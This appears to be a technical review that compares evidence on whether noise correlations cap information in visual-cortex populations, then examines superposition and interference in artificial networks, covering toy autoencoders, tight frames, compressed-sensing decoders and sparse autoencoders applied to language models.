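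Differential correlations add covariance in proportion to the product of two neurons' slopes. Smith and Parker found such a relationship within each area, but it was weak. The correlation between the pairs' noise correlations and the products of their slopes was 0.03 to 0.05 in the primary visual cortex and 0.07 to 0.08 in V4. These values were statistically significant because each area had about 20,000 combinations of neuron pair and depth, many of which shared neurons. Limited-range correlations could produce the same relationship without capping information, so this relationship is only weak evidence for a cap.

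Removing the noise correlations raised the estimated information in these small groups when all the units came from either area alone. In groups that mixed both areas, removing them made no significant difference when the analysis included shared fluctuations lasting up to 150 milliseconds. A decoder with access to both areas might therefore avoid some of the noise that affects each one separately. Smith and Parker did not estimate a limit for larger populations. Their curves of information against group size flatten partly because they added the most informative units first.

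Their behavioural result is harder to interpret. In V4, the relationship between noise correlations and slopes was stronger before correct choices than before mistakes, although differential noise should make mistakes more likely. One explanation they offer is that other correlations weaken before correct choices.

### Measuring information with few trials

Measuring linear Fisher information in the recorded neurons is difficult even without extrapolation. The formula requires μ′ and Σ, but experimenters can only estimate them from a limited number of trials. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues showed in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (2015) that putting these estimates straight into the formula overestimates the information, for two reasons.

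One reason is that the formula squares the change in the mean responses. Errors in the measured means are as likely to be positive as negative, but their squares are always positive, so they look like signal. The other reason is that the formula inverts the covariance matrix. With few trials, the noise seems unusually small along some directions by chance, and the inversion makes these directions seem informative.

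If the noise is Gaussian, both errors have a known average size and can be removed. For N neurons and T trials of each of two stimuli that are Δ degrees apart, the corrected estimate is

Î = (μ̂′ᵀ S⁻¹ μ̂′) × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/(TΔ²)

Here μ̂′ is the measured difference in mean responses divided by Δ, and S is the measured covariance matrix. The fraction corrects for the inversion, and the last term subtracts the false signal.

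Suppose 50 neurons carry no information about two stimuli 1° apart, and the experimenter has 50 trials of each stimulus. The uncorrected estimate would still average about 4.2 per square degree. With 90 such neurons and the same number of trials, it would average about 50. The uncorrected estimate could therefore rise faster and faster as neurons are added, even when they carry no information.

The common alternative is to train a decoder on some of the trials and test it on the others. This underestimates the information, because a decoder trained on limited data is not the best possible one. In simulations with 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues found that this method needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to reach 90% of the true information. With 250 trials per stimulus, its typical error was 24%, compared with 11% for the corrected formula.

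They also compared the methods on recordings of 52 units in the primary visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque, with 900 trials of each of two orientations. The corrected formula came within 10% of its final value after 100 trials. The decoder's training and test results, which should bracket the true value, still differed by 18% after all 900. The Gaussian assumption caused noticeable errors only when the neurons fired very few spikes per trial.

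The decoder's shortfall generally grows when neurons are added but trials are not, so information can appear to level off while it is still increasing. This is unlikely to explain the result of Kafashan and colleagues, who used the corrected formula and had at least as many trials of each direction as neurons.

The corrected formula works only if T, the number of trials of each stimulus, is greater than (N + 2)/2, where N is the number of neurons. Otherwise, the measured covariance matrix has no inverse. The formula is very imprecise when T is just above this threshold. With 20,000 neurons, it would require more than 10,000 trials of each stimulus.

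### Recordings of 20,000 neurons

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice. The mice passively viewed still stripes at orientations between 43° and 47°, with up to about 1,000 trials per degree. According to Moosavi and colleagues, the 2021 study's lower bound on linear Fisher information did not clearly level off within the recorded population. But Stringer's team also fitted a curve of the form c₁ + c₂/N to the decoder's performance. This curve implied a limit, because a positive c₁ leaves some error however large N becomes. The team expected that limit to be a conservative estimate of the cortex's precision.

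Moosavi and colleagues analysed the same recordings by a different method. They treated orientations up to 45° as one stimulus and those above 45° as another, which left between 1,855 and 2,654 trials of each. These were too few to apply the corrected formula to all the neurons, so they drew random subpopulations of different sizes and examined how the noise and the signal were spread across directions in the space of neural activity.

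As explained earlier, each perpendicular noise direction contributes the squared signal along it divided by its noise variance. Ranking the directions from the noisiest to the least noisy, and writing λᵢ for the noise variance along direction i and qᵢ for its share of the squared signal, gives

I_N = |μ′|² × (q₁/λ₁ + q₂/λ₂ + … + q_N/λ_N)

Moosavi's team found two regularities in these quantities. One concerns the noise variances. When the team multiplied them by N^α and plotted them against i/N, subpopulations of every size gave the same curve. Among the noisiest directions, this curve implies that

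λᵢ is proportional to N / i^(1+α)

The variance along each of the top directions grows in proportion to N, as the squared signal does, so noise in these directions could cap information. The exponent α describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, and was 0.164 in mouse TX42.

The other regularity is that the signal share qᵢ was proportional to λᵢ^γ. If γ were 0, the signal would be spread evenly over all directions. A larger γ concentrates more of the signal in the noisiest directions, where it is hardest to read. In TX42, γ was 1.415.

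The two exponents determine whether there is a cap. Direction i contributes |μ′|²qᵢ/λᵢ to the information. For the noisiest directions, the factors of N cancel, and the contribution is proportional to

1 / i^((1+α)(γ−1))

Adding more neurons adds more directions, so the question is whether the sum of these terms approaches a limit. A sum of terms 1/iᵖ does so only if p is greater than 1. There is therefore a cap only if (1 + α)(γ − 1) is greater than 1, or equivalently if γ is greater than

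γc = (2 + α)/(1 + α)

For TX42, the measured γ of 1.415 is well below γc, which is 1.859, so the terms shrink too slowly for the sum to converge. The hundredth direction still contributes about 11% as much as the first. Information in large populations grows roughly as N^0.517, so doubling the number of neurons raises information by about 43%, and ten times as many neurons carry about 3.3 times as much.

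The table shows what these exponents imply if the power law holds for every direction. The first direction's contribution is 1, and α is 0.164 throughout. The last column uses γ = 2, which gives a cap.

| Neurons | Total with γ = 1.415 | Total with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 225 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 742 | 5.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 6.7 |

Even with γ = 2, information is still rising at 100,000 neurons, where it has reached about 86% of the cap. Continued growth within a recording therefore does not rule out a cap, and the argument depends on the exponents.

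A limited number of trials also distorts the exponents, because large noise variances tend to be overestimated, small ones tend to be underestimated, and the directions themselves are uncertain. Moosavi and colleagues partly corrected for this by estimating γ from increasing numbers of trials and extrapolating to an infinite number, which gave the value of 1.415. For a fuller correction, they then simulated experiments with known noise and signal, and adjusted both until the simulated measurements matched the real ones. A further step removed the error in the measured signal. Averaged over the five mice, the corrected α was 0.10 and the corrected γ was 1.26, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between mice. The critical value was 1.91, and γ was below it in every mouse. At these averages, information would grow roughly as N^0.71, faster than the uncorrected values imply.

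The team also rescaled each neuron's activity, for example by dividing it by its standard deviation. This changes the noise variances but not the linear Fisher information, since a decoder can rescale its weights to compensate. After rescaling, the variance along even the noisiest direction seemed to grow more slowly than N. If that continues, the signal eventually outgrows the noise in every direction, and information has no cap regardless of γ. This check does not require measuring how the signal lines up with the noise.

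### Why the extrapolations disagree

A curve that levels off can closely fit information that keeps growing, so a good fit does not show that information levels off. Suppose that information grows as the square root of the number of neurons, so that it is 10 with 100 neurons and 20 with 400. The formula that Kafashan and colleagues used can match both values exactly, with a cap of 30. Between 100 and 400 neurons, the two curves differ by at most about 6%. At 10,000 neurons, the fitted curve gives 29, but the true value is 100.

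Moosavi and colleagues object that the studies by Bartolo's and Rumyantsev's teams, among others, cannot establish a cap from a good fit over a limited range, because the size of any differential correlations is unknown and information could grow in many ways without them. Kafashan and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They tried several assumptions about how information would grow without differential correlations, and growth in proportion to N fitted best. They also acknowledged that their measurements could not rule out renewed growth in larger populations.

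The other main objection is to methods that discard the less noisy directions, which contain little of the activity's variability. If an analysis keeps only the ten noisiest directions, the information it measures will level off even if the full population has no cap, because under the power laws above each of those directions contributes an amount that doesn't depend on population size. Moosavi and colleagues confirmed this when they applied the method of Rumyantsev's team to simulated activity whose information had no limit and found that the measured information still levelled off.

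The recordings of Kafashan and colleagues also show how much information the less noisy directions can hold. About 38% of the directions accounted for 90% of the noise variance but contained only 59% of the information. Recovering 90% of the information took about 87% of the directions. The team kept all the directions when estimating the cap, so this objection does not apply to their estimate.

The case against a cap has weaknesses too. Although Stringer's study recorded about 20,000 neurons in each mouse, Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ for TX42 from subpopulations of 1,000 to 2,500. Applying the result to the whole primary visual cortex means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100. A weak differential correlation could easily go unnoticed in such small subpopulations. If the cap were ten times the information a subpopulation would otherwise carry, it would reduce that information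 by only about 9%. The power laws might fit well at that size and fail in a larger population.

They must fail at some population size, because the retina supplies only finite information. Moosavi and colleagues accept this, and say that their theory leaves out the limits set by the retina and by the number of neurons in the brain. Their result is better read as evidence that noise correlations have not begun to cap information in the populations they analysed. The exponents do not indicate the population size at which the retinal limit would take effect.

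Noise from the recording equipment could also hide a cap. Suppose the cap is 100 and each neuron would add 1 unit of information without differential correlations. By the formula above, 1,900 neurons would reach 95% of the cap. If independent recording noise reduced each neuron's contribution to 0.1, the cap would stay the same, but it would take 19,000 neurons to reach 95% of it. Kafashan and colleagues suggest that this may be why information in recordings of about 20,000 neurons levels off at larger population sizes than they estimated. Those recordings were noisier than their own because they scanned the cortex 3 times per second instead of 30.

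Simulations by Moosavi and colleagues also show that when γ is large, hardly any of the signal lies in the quieter directions, and its share there is hard to measure. The estimated exponents can then drift towards the boundary between capped and uncapped information, so the team advises caution in that range. The corrected values from the mice are some distance from the boundary, which makes this less of a concern for their main result.

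Recording more neurons would help only with more trials. Kafashan and colleagues say that precise estimates require about as many trials of each stimulus as there are neurons. In Stringer's experiment, each trial and the pause after it took about 1.4 seconds. At that rate, showing each of two stimuli 20,000 times would take more than 15 hours. The mouse's alertness and movement would change during that time, and both affect the noise. In Kafashan's recordings, for example, mice that ran more had more information in their visual cortex and a higher estimated cap.

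All of these studies found that noise correlations make cortical neurons redundant, so information grows more slowly as neurons are added than it would with independent noise. The evidence does not yet show whether information stops growing before all the neurons in an area are included. The best evidence for a cap depends on the shape of a curve fitted to a few hundred neurons, and the best evidence against one depends on two exponents staying the same over a much larger range than anyone has measured.

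### Fisher information and mutual information

These studies all measure how well a decoder can detect small changes around one stimulus or tell two stimuli apart. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, by Mahuas and colleagues, raises the separate objection that the effect of differential correlations can reverse under mutual information. Mutual information measures how much the responses reveal about which stimulus in the whole range was present.

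The paper models two neurons that encode an angle, such as a direction of motion. Compared with uncorrelated noise, differential correlations always lowered Fisher information, but they raised mutual information by increasing amounts as they became stronger.

Mahuas and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature. Plotted against each other, the two neurons' mean responses trace a curve as the angle changes. Differential noise pushes the response along the tangent to the curve at the current angle. A small push leaves the response close to the curve, where it looks like the response to a slightly different angle, but a large push can move it away from the curve, where it matches no angle's mean response. A decoder that uses the whole curve can then detect that noise has shifted the response. Fisher information does not capture this because it depends only on the slope of the curve at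 one point.

The team also found helpful noise correlations in recordings from the rat retina, but did not test whether they were differential. Neighbouring output cells had positive noise correlations under all three stimuli. These correlations reduced mutual information for a flickering checkerboard and increased it for moving disks, for which the noise correlations were about as strong as the signal correlations. For drifting stripes, they increased information in some pairs and reduced it in others, depending on the sign of the signal correlation. These results are for pairs of cells, so they do not show whether information is capped in a large population.

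Whether the objection removes a cap depends on where the noise comes from. In the earlier example of the secretly turned bar, the neurons' mean response moves along the curve. Even a decoder with unlimited neurons can recover only the turned orientation, not the one the experimenter started from. If the starting orientations are equally likely across 180° and the turns are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1°, mutual information cannot exceed about 8.8 bits, which is enough to identify one of about 435 equally likely orientations. Noise that arises in the cortex and pushes activity along a straight line need not impose the same limit, because a large enough push may move the activity off the curve.

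## The view that interference is noise that limits each feature

Many researchers who study superposition treat interference as noise. In their account, packing many features into few dimensions adds some error to every feature the network stores. The size of the error depends on how many other features are active and how much the feature directions overlap. Simple formulas based on this account predict much of what small trained networks do.

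### A small network that noisily simulates a larger one

The view goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then restore it. The network superposes d feature values in an activation vector h with m dimensions, and then estimates each value aᵢ as

âᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᵀh + bᵢ)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The bias bᵢ is a learned constant for each feature. The network is an autoencoder, which means that it reproduces its input, and it reads each feature along the same direction in which it stores it. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the squared error, which the experimenters can weight more heavily for some features than for others.

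Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew its value uniformly between 0 and 1. When all 20 features were always active, a network with five dimensions represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse (usually zero), the network represented more than five of them in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU always represented only the five most important features.

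Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example of this trade-off, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store feature 1 and always output zero for feature 2. Its squared error would then be 1 whenever feature 2 is active, for an average error of p. It could instead store the features in opposite directions, so that h = a₁ − a₂, and read feature 1 from h and feature 2 from −h. After the ReLU, both readouts are correct unless both features are active. In that case h is zero, so both readouts are zero, which gives an average error of 2p².

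If p is 0.05, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.05, and overlapping the two features gives a loss of 0.005. Overlap gives the lower loss whenever p is below ½. A dropped feature causes an error every time it occurs, but in this example interference causes an error only when the two features occur together, which is rare if the features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues used such results to propose a broader hypothesis. They imagine a much larger network with a separate unit for every feature, in which most units are inactive on any given input. On this view, the observed network is "noisily simulating" the larger one, because it represents the same features but with interference. In small experiments, they found that a network could also compute with superposed features, for example by taking the absolute value of each. They say it is very unclear how far any of this generalises to real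 networks.

### Why interference looks like noise to a fixed readout

A decoder that always reads feature i along wᵢ gives scattered readouts even when the feature's value stays the same, because the other features vary. A single readout does not show how much of it came from feature i.

If many features are active and each overlap is small, this scatter is the sum of many small terms. If the features also vary almost independently, the sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, like much ordinary noise.

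If every feature direction has length 1 and wⱼ is chosen at random, independently of wᵢ, the overlap wᵢᵀwⱼ has variance 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average is zero and its variance is the average of its square. The squares of wⱼ's components along any m perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. One of those axes can point along wᵢ, and wⱼ's component along that axis is the overlap.

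Now let k other features be active. The interference is the sum of their values, each multiplied by its overlap with wᵢ. Since the overlaps are independent and average zero, their variances add:

variance of interference = k × (mean square of the active values) / m

In a real network, the directions stay fixed and the set of active features changes from input to input. The result is nearly the same, because feature i's squared overlaps with thousands of other features average close to 1/m. If the interference has a nonzero mean across inputs, the bias can subtract it.

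For example, take 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 50 features active at a time, each with the value 1. The variance of the interference is 50/1,000 = 0.05, so its standard deviation is about 0.22. Readouts scatter by about this much around 1 for active features and around 0 for inactive ones. If a decoder counts a feature as active when its readout exceeds ½, the Gaussian approximation implies that it misses fewer than one of the 50 active features per input but wrongly reports about 126 of the 9,950 inactive ones as active. With 4,000 dimensions, the standard deviation halves and the false reports fall to about 0.04 per input.

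Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this reasoning into a guarantee. For random directions, any given set of k active features and values between −1 and 1, every readout is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if there is no other noise and

m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

About 5,800 dimensions are enough for 10,000 features with 50 active at once, an allowed error of ½ and a failure probability of 1%. Raising the total to a million features increases the requirement only to about 7,600 dimensions, but doubling the number of active features doubles it. The limit on each feature therefore depends mostly on how many features are active at once, and much less on how many the network can represent.

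Vompa also includes ordinary noise in h, which shares a single error allowance with the interference. Because the two are independent, their variances add, so more of one reduces how much of the other can be tolerated. Simulations with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions supported the Gaussian approximation, which predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) treats single neurons in a similar way. It compares a feature's contribution to a neuron's activity with the interference from other features plus a fixed amount of noise, and it ignores covariance between features.

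These calculations describe typical inputs. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03 in size. If all 50 active features had overlaps of that size with the same sign, the interference would be about 1.6, more than the signal from an active feature. This combination is very unlikely by chance, but someone could choose it deliberately. Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks by slightly changing many features whose interference added up in one readout. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and the vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to such weaknesses in practice.

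A guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features requires more width. Vompa cites a proof by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) that the required width grows nearly as k² for any fixed linear decoder.

### The least possible overlap and the error it causes

Random directions do not minimize interference, so a trained network might arrange its features to interfere less. The lower bound given earlier, a total squared overlap of d(d − m)/m, limits how much less. Shi and colleagues note that directions reach this minimum exactly when they form a tight frame, meaning that their squared components along every axis add up to d/m. For example, five arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame, and their squared overlaps add up to 7.5, or 1.5 per feature.

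For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for random directions. The best arrangement would reduce the variance of the interference by only about 10%. The reduction is larger when the load is close to 1, and at a load of exactly 1 the interference can disappear.

The bound on overlap leads to a bound on error. Suppose that every feature has variance σ² and that the features are uncorrelated. If the decoder reads feature i along wᵢ, the variance of its error is σ² times the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with all the others. Adding this up over all features gives

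total error ≥ σ² × d(d − m)/m

The average error per feature is at least σ²(d/m − 1), where σ² is each feature's variance and d/m is the load. When the load is above 2, the average error exceeds σ², so by this measure the decoder does worse than one that ignores h and always outputs each feature's mean.

In the example with 10,000 features, readouts along the feature directions still separate active features from inactive ones fairly well, as the earlier figures showed, despite their large squared error. Each feature is active on 0.5% of inputs, so its variance is about 0.005. The load is 10, and the bound gives an average squared error of about 0.045. A decoder that always answered "inactive" would have an average squared error of 0.005, but it would never detect an active feature. About 99.5% of the readouts' total squared error falls on inactive features.

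The bound on error depends on how much each feature varies and how the features are correlated. If some features vary much more than others, the network can give those features perpendicular directions and confine the overlap to features that hardly vary, which reduces the total error. Correlations between features can increase or decrease the error. In the earlier example of three arrows 120° apart, the interference with feature 1 is −½(a₂ + a₃). If features 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, the variance of this interference is σ²/2. If they always have the same value, the variance doubles to σ², and if their values are always opposite, it is zero.

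The derivation also assumes that no nonlinearity follows the inner product. Elhage's autoencoder breaks this assumption because it adds a negative bias and then applies a ReLU, which can set small readouts to zero. This removes much of the error on inactive features, but the bias also lowers the readouts of active ones.

### Predicting how many features a network represents

The most detailed success of the noise view is a prediction of how many features a network will represent. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on equally important features. Their main experiments used 10,000 features. An average of 50 were active on each input, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2.

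In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. These networks represented some features with directions of length around 1, while the directions of the others shrank almost to nothing. Wider networks represented more of the features, and the widest represented all of them. The number of represented features, r, was always greater than the number of dimensions, so there was superposition at every width.

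To explain this, Guo and colleagues replaced the interference with Gaussian noise. They assumed that the represented features reach the lower bound on overlap. Dividing the bound for r features by the number of ordered pairs gives the average squared overlap, so the variance of the noise is

(number of active represented features) × (mean square of the active values) × (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

This formula gives the total error for any r. Leaving a feature out adds approximately its own variance to the error, whatever the width. Including it removes most of that error but adds interference to every other represented feature. The predicted r is the one with the smallest total error, and it closely matched the number of features that trained networks represented.

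The theory also predicts the width at which a network begins to represent every feature. When many features are active but they are still a small fraction of the total, this critical width grows as

m* ∼ k × ln(d/k)

where k is the average number of active features. For the main experiments, the approximation gives about 265 dimensions, and the trained networks with 350 or more did represent every feature. The critical width is twice the width at which storing a feature and dropping it would cost the same, because each stored feature also makes the others harder to read.

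Well below the critical width, the error comes mainly from missing features, so it grows in proportion to k and changes little with width. Well above the critical width, it comes mainly from interference. Each active feature has an error variance proportional to k/m, and there are k active features, so the total error grows approximately as k²/m. The bias contributes a logarithmic factor because it has to be several standard deviations below zero to keep the many inactive features at zero. In the limit that Guo and colleagues analyse, the bias is √(2 ln(d/k)) standard deviations below zero, or about 3.3 for 50 active features out of 10,000.

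The predictions were less accurate when some features occurred more often than others. Trained networks gave frequent features more room, so those features received less interference, and the overall error fell. The simplest form of the theory treats all represented features alike and predicts no such change. Guo and colleagues could explain the direction of the effect by letting the amount of room vary between features, but their correction is accurate only for small differences in frequency.

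The interference was also not always Gaussian. To isolate it, Guo and colleagues trained a version of the network in which all feature directions had the same length. The variance of the overlaps matched the lower bound, but as the width increased, the distribution of the interference became lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian. Only large positive values pass through the bias and the ReLU to cause false readings of inactive features, so training had reduced the harmful part of the interference without reducing its variance. As a result, the Gaussian theory slightly overestimated the error. The lopsidedness shrinks as features come to far outnumber dimensions, so the noise approximation works best in that regime.

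### Larger networks and better decoders

A cap on the information about a feature would have to persist as the network grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides evidence that interference affects the performance of larger networks, but also that it shrinks as they grow. When the paper's autoencoders represented all the features, their error fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The average squared overlap between feature vectors falls at the same rate.

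They then examined four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, the word or word fragment that a model predicts, as a feature, and took its direction from the model's final layer of weights. The mean squared overlap again fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the prediction error that depended on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Shi and colleagues caution that such fits support a connection between superposition and performance but do not establish the mechanism.

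Even if interference is the mechanism, these results are not evidence of a cap. The fitted error approaches a value above zero in very wide models, but Liu and colleagues suggest that this remainder may come from uncertainty in language itself. Widening the network would not reduce that uncertainty, even if its feature directions did not overlap.

The results do not rule out a cap either, because the load fell as m increased. The autoencoders had a fixed number of features, and a model family's vocabulary stays about the same size as the models get wider. The harder case is a constant load, where the variance formula shows that the outcome depends on how many features are active at once. The table assumes random directions, a load of 10 and active values of 1.

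| Dimensions | Features | Standard deviation of interference with 50 active features | Standard deviation with 0.5% of features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

If the number of active features stays at 50, interference fades as the network gets wider. It persists only if the number of active features grows in proportion to the width. In a toy model, the experimenter sets this number. In a language model, it depends on how many properties of a text the network represents at once. Whether wider networks represent proportionally more is an empirical question.

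The argument for this view also leaves open whether a better decoder would remove the error. For uncorrelated features with equal variances, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder has a total error of σ²(d − m). If the feature directions form a tight frame, reading along them gives an error larger than this by a factor equal to the load. For the pentagon, the best decoder lowers the error per feature from 1.5σ² to 0.6σ². But it does so only by multiplying every readout by m/d, which shrinks the signal as much as the interference. It is no better at telling active features from inactive ones, so in this case the noise view holds for every linear decoder.

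A nonlinear decoder could correct for interference by detecting which features are active, because the interference comes from features that are themselves represented in h. Even the simple ReLU can make a large difference. In the example with two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the ReLU decoder leaves only about 5% unexplained.

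## The view that interference can be removed or put to use

The formulas behind the noise view assume that a decoder reads each feature separately. A decoder that also estimates the other features could subtract their interference. Prieto and colleagues object that interference can make a readout more accurate when features tend to occur together, because a trace of one feature is then evidence for another.

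### Two features in one dimension

The code h = a₁ − a₂ from the previous section shows how much the choice of decoder matters. Each feature is again independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The table compares two estimates of a₁ at p = 0.01.

| Active features | Frequency | h | Best linear estimate of a₁ | ReLU estimate of a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
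| Feature 1 only | 0.99% | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.99% | −1 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The best linear estimate is p + h/2. It is wrong by about a half whenever exactly one feature is active. A weight of 1 on h would read feature 1 correctly but would turn feature 2 into a reading of −1, so the best weight is a compromise. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), h has variance 2p(1 − p), and the covariance of a₁ with h is p(1 − p). The share of a₁'s variance that a linear decoder can explain is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

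[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = ½

The probability p cancels, so making the features rarer does not help a linear decoder.

The ReLU decoder makes an error only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², and the squared error is then 1. As Shi and colleagues calculate, the share of variance it explains is

1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A low score for a linear decoder therefore does not show that h lacks the feature.

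Linear Fisher information does not capture this difference. With a₁ fixed, the interference −a₂ has variance 0.0099, so the information about a₁ is about 101, the same as if h contained Gaussian noise of that variance. But Gaussian noise would slightly disturb nearly every reading, whereas the interference is exactly zero on 99% of inputs and −1 on the rest, and a nonlinear decoder can use that pattern.

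Part of the gap between 50% and 99% comes from scoring the decoders by squared error. If the task is only to detect feature 1, a threshold of ½ on h gives the right answer unless both features are active. The ReLU can't improve on that threshold, because it never reverses the order of two readouts, but it does improve the estimated values by turning −1 into 0.

The ReLU also succeeds only if feature values are never negative. If each feature could be −1 as often as 1, then h = 1 could mean either a₁ = 1 or a₂ = −1. For rare features, the two cases would be equally likely, and no decoder could explain much more than half of the variance.

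### Subtracting the neighbours in a cluster

A linear decoder can remove interference too, if the interfering features leave traces elsewhere in h. Suppose that feature i has ten neighbours, and that each neighbour's direction has an inner product of 0.5 with wᵢ. The rest of each neighbour's direction lies along a private axis uⱼ, which is perpendicular to wᵢ and to the other private axes. With all feature directions of length 1,

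wⱼ = 0.5wᵢ + 0.866uⱼ

The neighbours vary independently, each with variance 0.01. The residual, which stands for everything else in h, adds variance 0.001 in every direction.

A readout along wᵢ picks up half of each neighbour's value. With feature i fixed, its variance is

10 × 0.5² × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.026

The information is therefore 1/0.026, or about 38.

The best linear readout also uses the private axes. Along uⱼ it finds 0.866aⱼ plus the residual, with no contribution from feature i. This provides an information of 0.75/0.001 = 750 about aⱼ. The neighbour's own small variance is worth another 1/0.01 = 100, because it already limits how far aⱼ is likely to be from its mean. The best linear estimate of aⱼ thus has an error variance of 1/850, or about 0.00118. Subtracting half of each neighbour's estimated value from the readout along wᵢ leaves a variance of

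10 × 0.5² × 0.00118 + 0.001 ≈ 0.00394

The information rises to about 254, the value of μ′ᵀΣ⁻¹μ′ for this cluster. If feature i also has variance 0.01, its standard deviation is 0.1. Reading along wᵢ gives a typical error of 0.16, which is larger than that standard deviation, and the best readout reduces the error to 0.06.

Subtraction does not recover all the lost information. Without any neighbours, the information would be 1,000. A readout vector perpendicular to all ten neighbours' directions would remove their interference. But it would have to be about twice as long as wᵢ to read feature i at full strength, and a longer vector amplifies the residual more. This readout's information is about 231, slightly less than that of the best readout, which lets through a little interference but amplifies the residual less.

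Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that well-chosen readout vectors can allow accurate linear reading even when the feature directions are nearly parallel. In one of their constructions, every feature direction contains the same long component, and the readout vectors are almost perpendicular to it, so they respond mainly to the small differences between features. The construction needs long vectors. When all the vectors have length close to 1 and the allowed error is small, accurate linear reading again requires nearly perpendicular feature directions.

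The cluster's eleven features span eleven dimensions, which is also an advantage that many codes lack. The pentagon from the previous section stores five features in two dimensions, and the best linear decoder there could only shrink every readout. At high loads, a decoder needs to know something more about the features, usually that few of them are active at once.

### Using the fact that few features are active

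Such knowledge can remove the interference in the example of three arrows at 120°. When features 1 and 2 are active with value 1, the readouts along the three arrows are ½, ½ and −1. A ReLU changes them to ½, ½ and 0, but the values for both active features are still wrong. A better decoder subtracts the smallest readout from all three and multiplies the results by ⅔, which gives 1, 1 and 0.

This works because raising all three feature values by the same amount leaves h unchanged. The activation vector therefore determines the differences between the values but not their overall level. If the values are never negative and at least one feature is inactive, the smallest value must be zero, and the differences determine the rest. The decoder then recovers all three features exactly from two dimensions.

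Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering many values from fewer measurements when most values are zero. One of its standard decoders chooses the combination of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h. Another, called matching pursuit, finds the feature with the strongest readout, subtracts its contribution from h, and repeats this on what remains.

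In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and 50 active features, interference had a standard deviation of 0.22. If a decoder correctly identified 40 of the active features and removed them by repeated subtraction, the standard deviation for an inactive feature would fall to 0.1. Subtracting a feature that was not active would add interference.

Vompa tested learned versions of such decoders on two trained networks. Each decoder was part of a sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions and rebuilds an activation vector from a few of them. On the image model CLIP, a single-step decoder explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and 32 rounds of matching pursuit explained 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, both explained about 99.9%, but replacing the model's activations with the rebuilt ones raised its prediction loss by 0.100 with the single-step decoder and by 0.041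 with matching pursuit.

More steps did not always help. Another iterative decoder, which revises all its estimates together, raised the language model's loss by 0.132 after 16 steps, more than the single-step decoder did. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit can remove before it looks for smaller ones. Because the true features of both networks are unknown, these results measure only how well the decoders rebuild activations, not how accurately they recover the features.

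### Collisions and the price of linear readout

Subtraction has a limit that no decoder can overcome. In the code h = a₁ − a₂, h is zero both when neither feature is active and when both are. Because of this collision, a decoder that receives only h cannot distinguish the two cases. At p = 0.01, the first case is about 9,800 times as common as the second, so the best estimate when h is zero is almost exactly zero, which the ReLU already gives. Almost all of the 1% of variance that the ReLU decoder leaves unexplained is therefore unavoidable.

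The three arrows also have a collision, since all three features at equal strength produce the same h as no features. If each feature is independently active with probability 0.01 and value 1, this happens once in a million inputs, and the decoder that subtracts the smallest readout leaves about 0.01% of each feature's variance unexplained. But Shi and colleagues point out that h remains zero however large the common value of the three features becomes, so the possible error has no upper limit.

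Two combinations of feature values collide when the differences between their values, each multiplied by its feature's direction, add up to zero. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard condition for preventing collisions. Two combinations with at most k active features each can differ in at most 2k features, so they can't collide if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Any m + 1 directions in m dimensions are dependent, so the condition can hold only if k is at most m/2.

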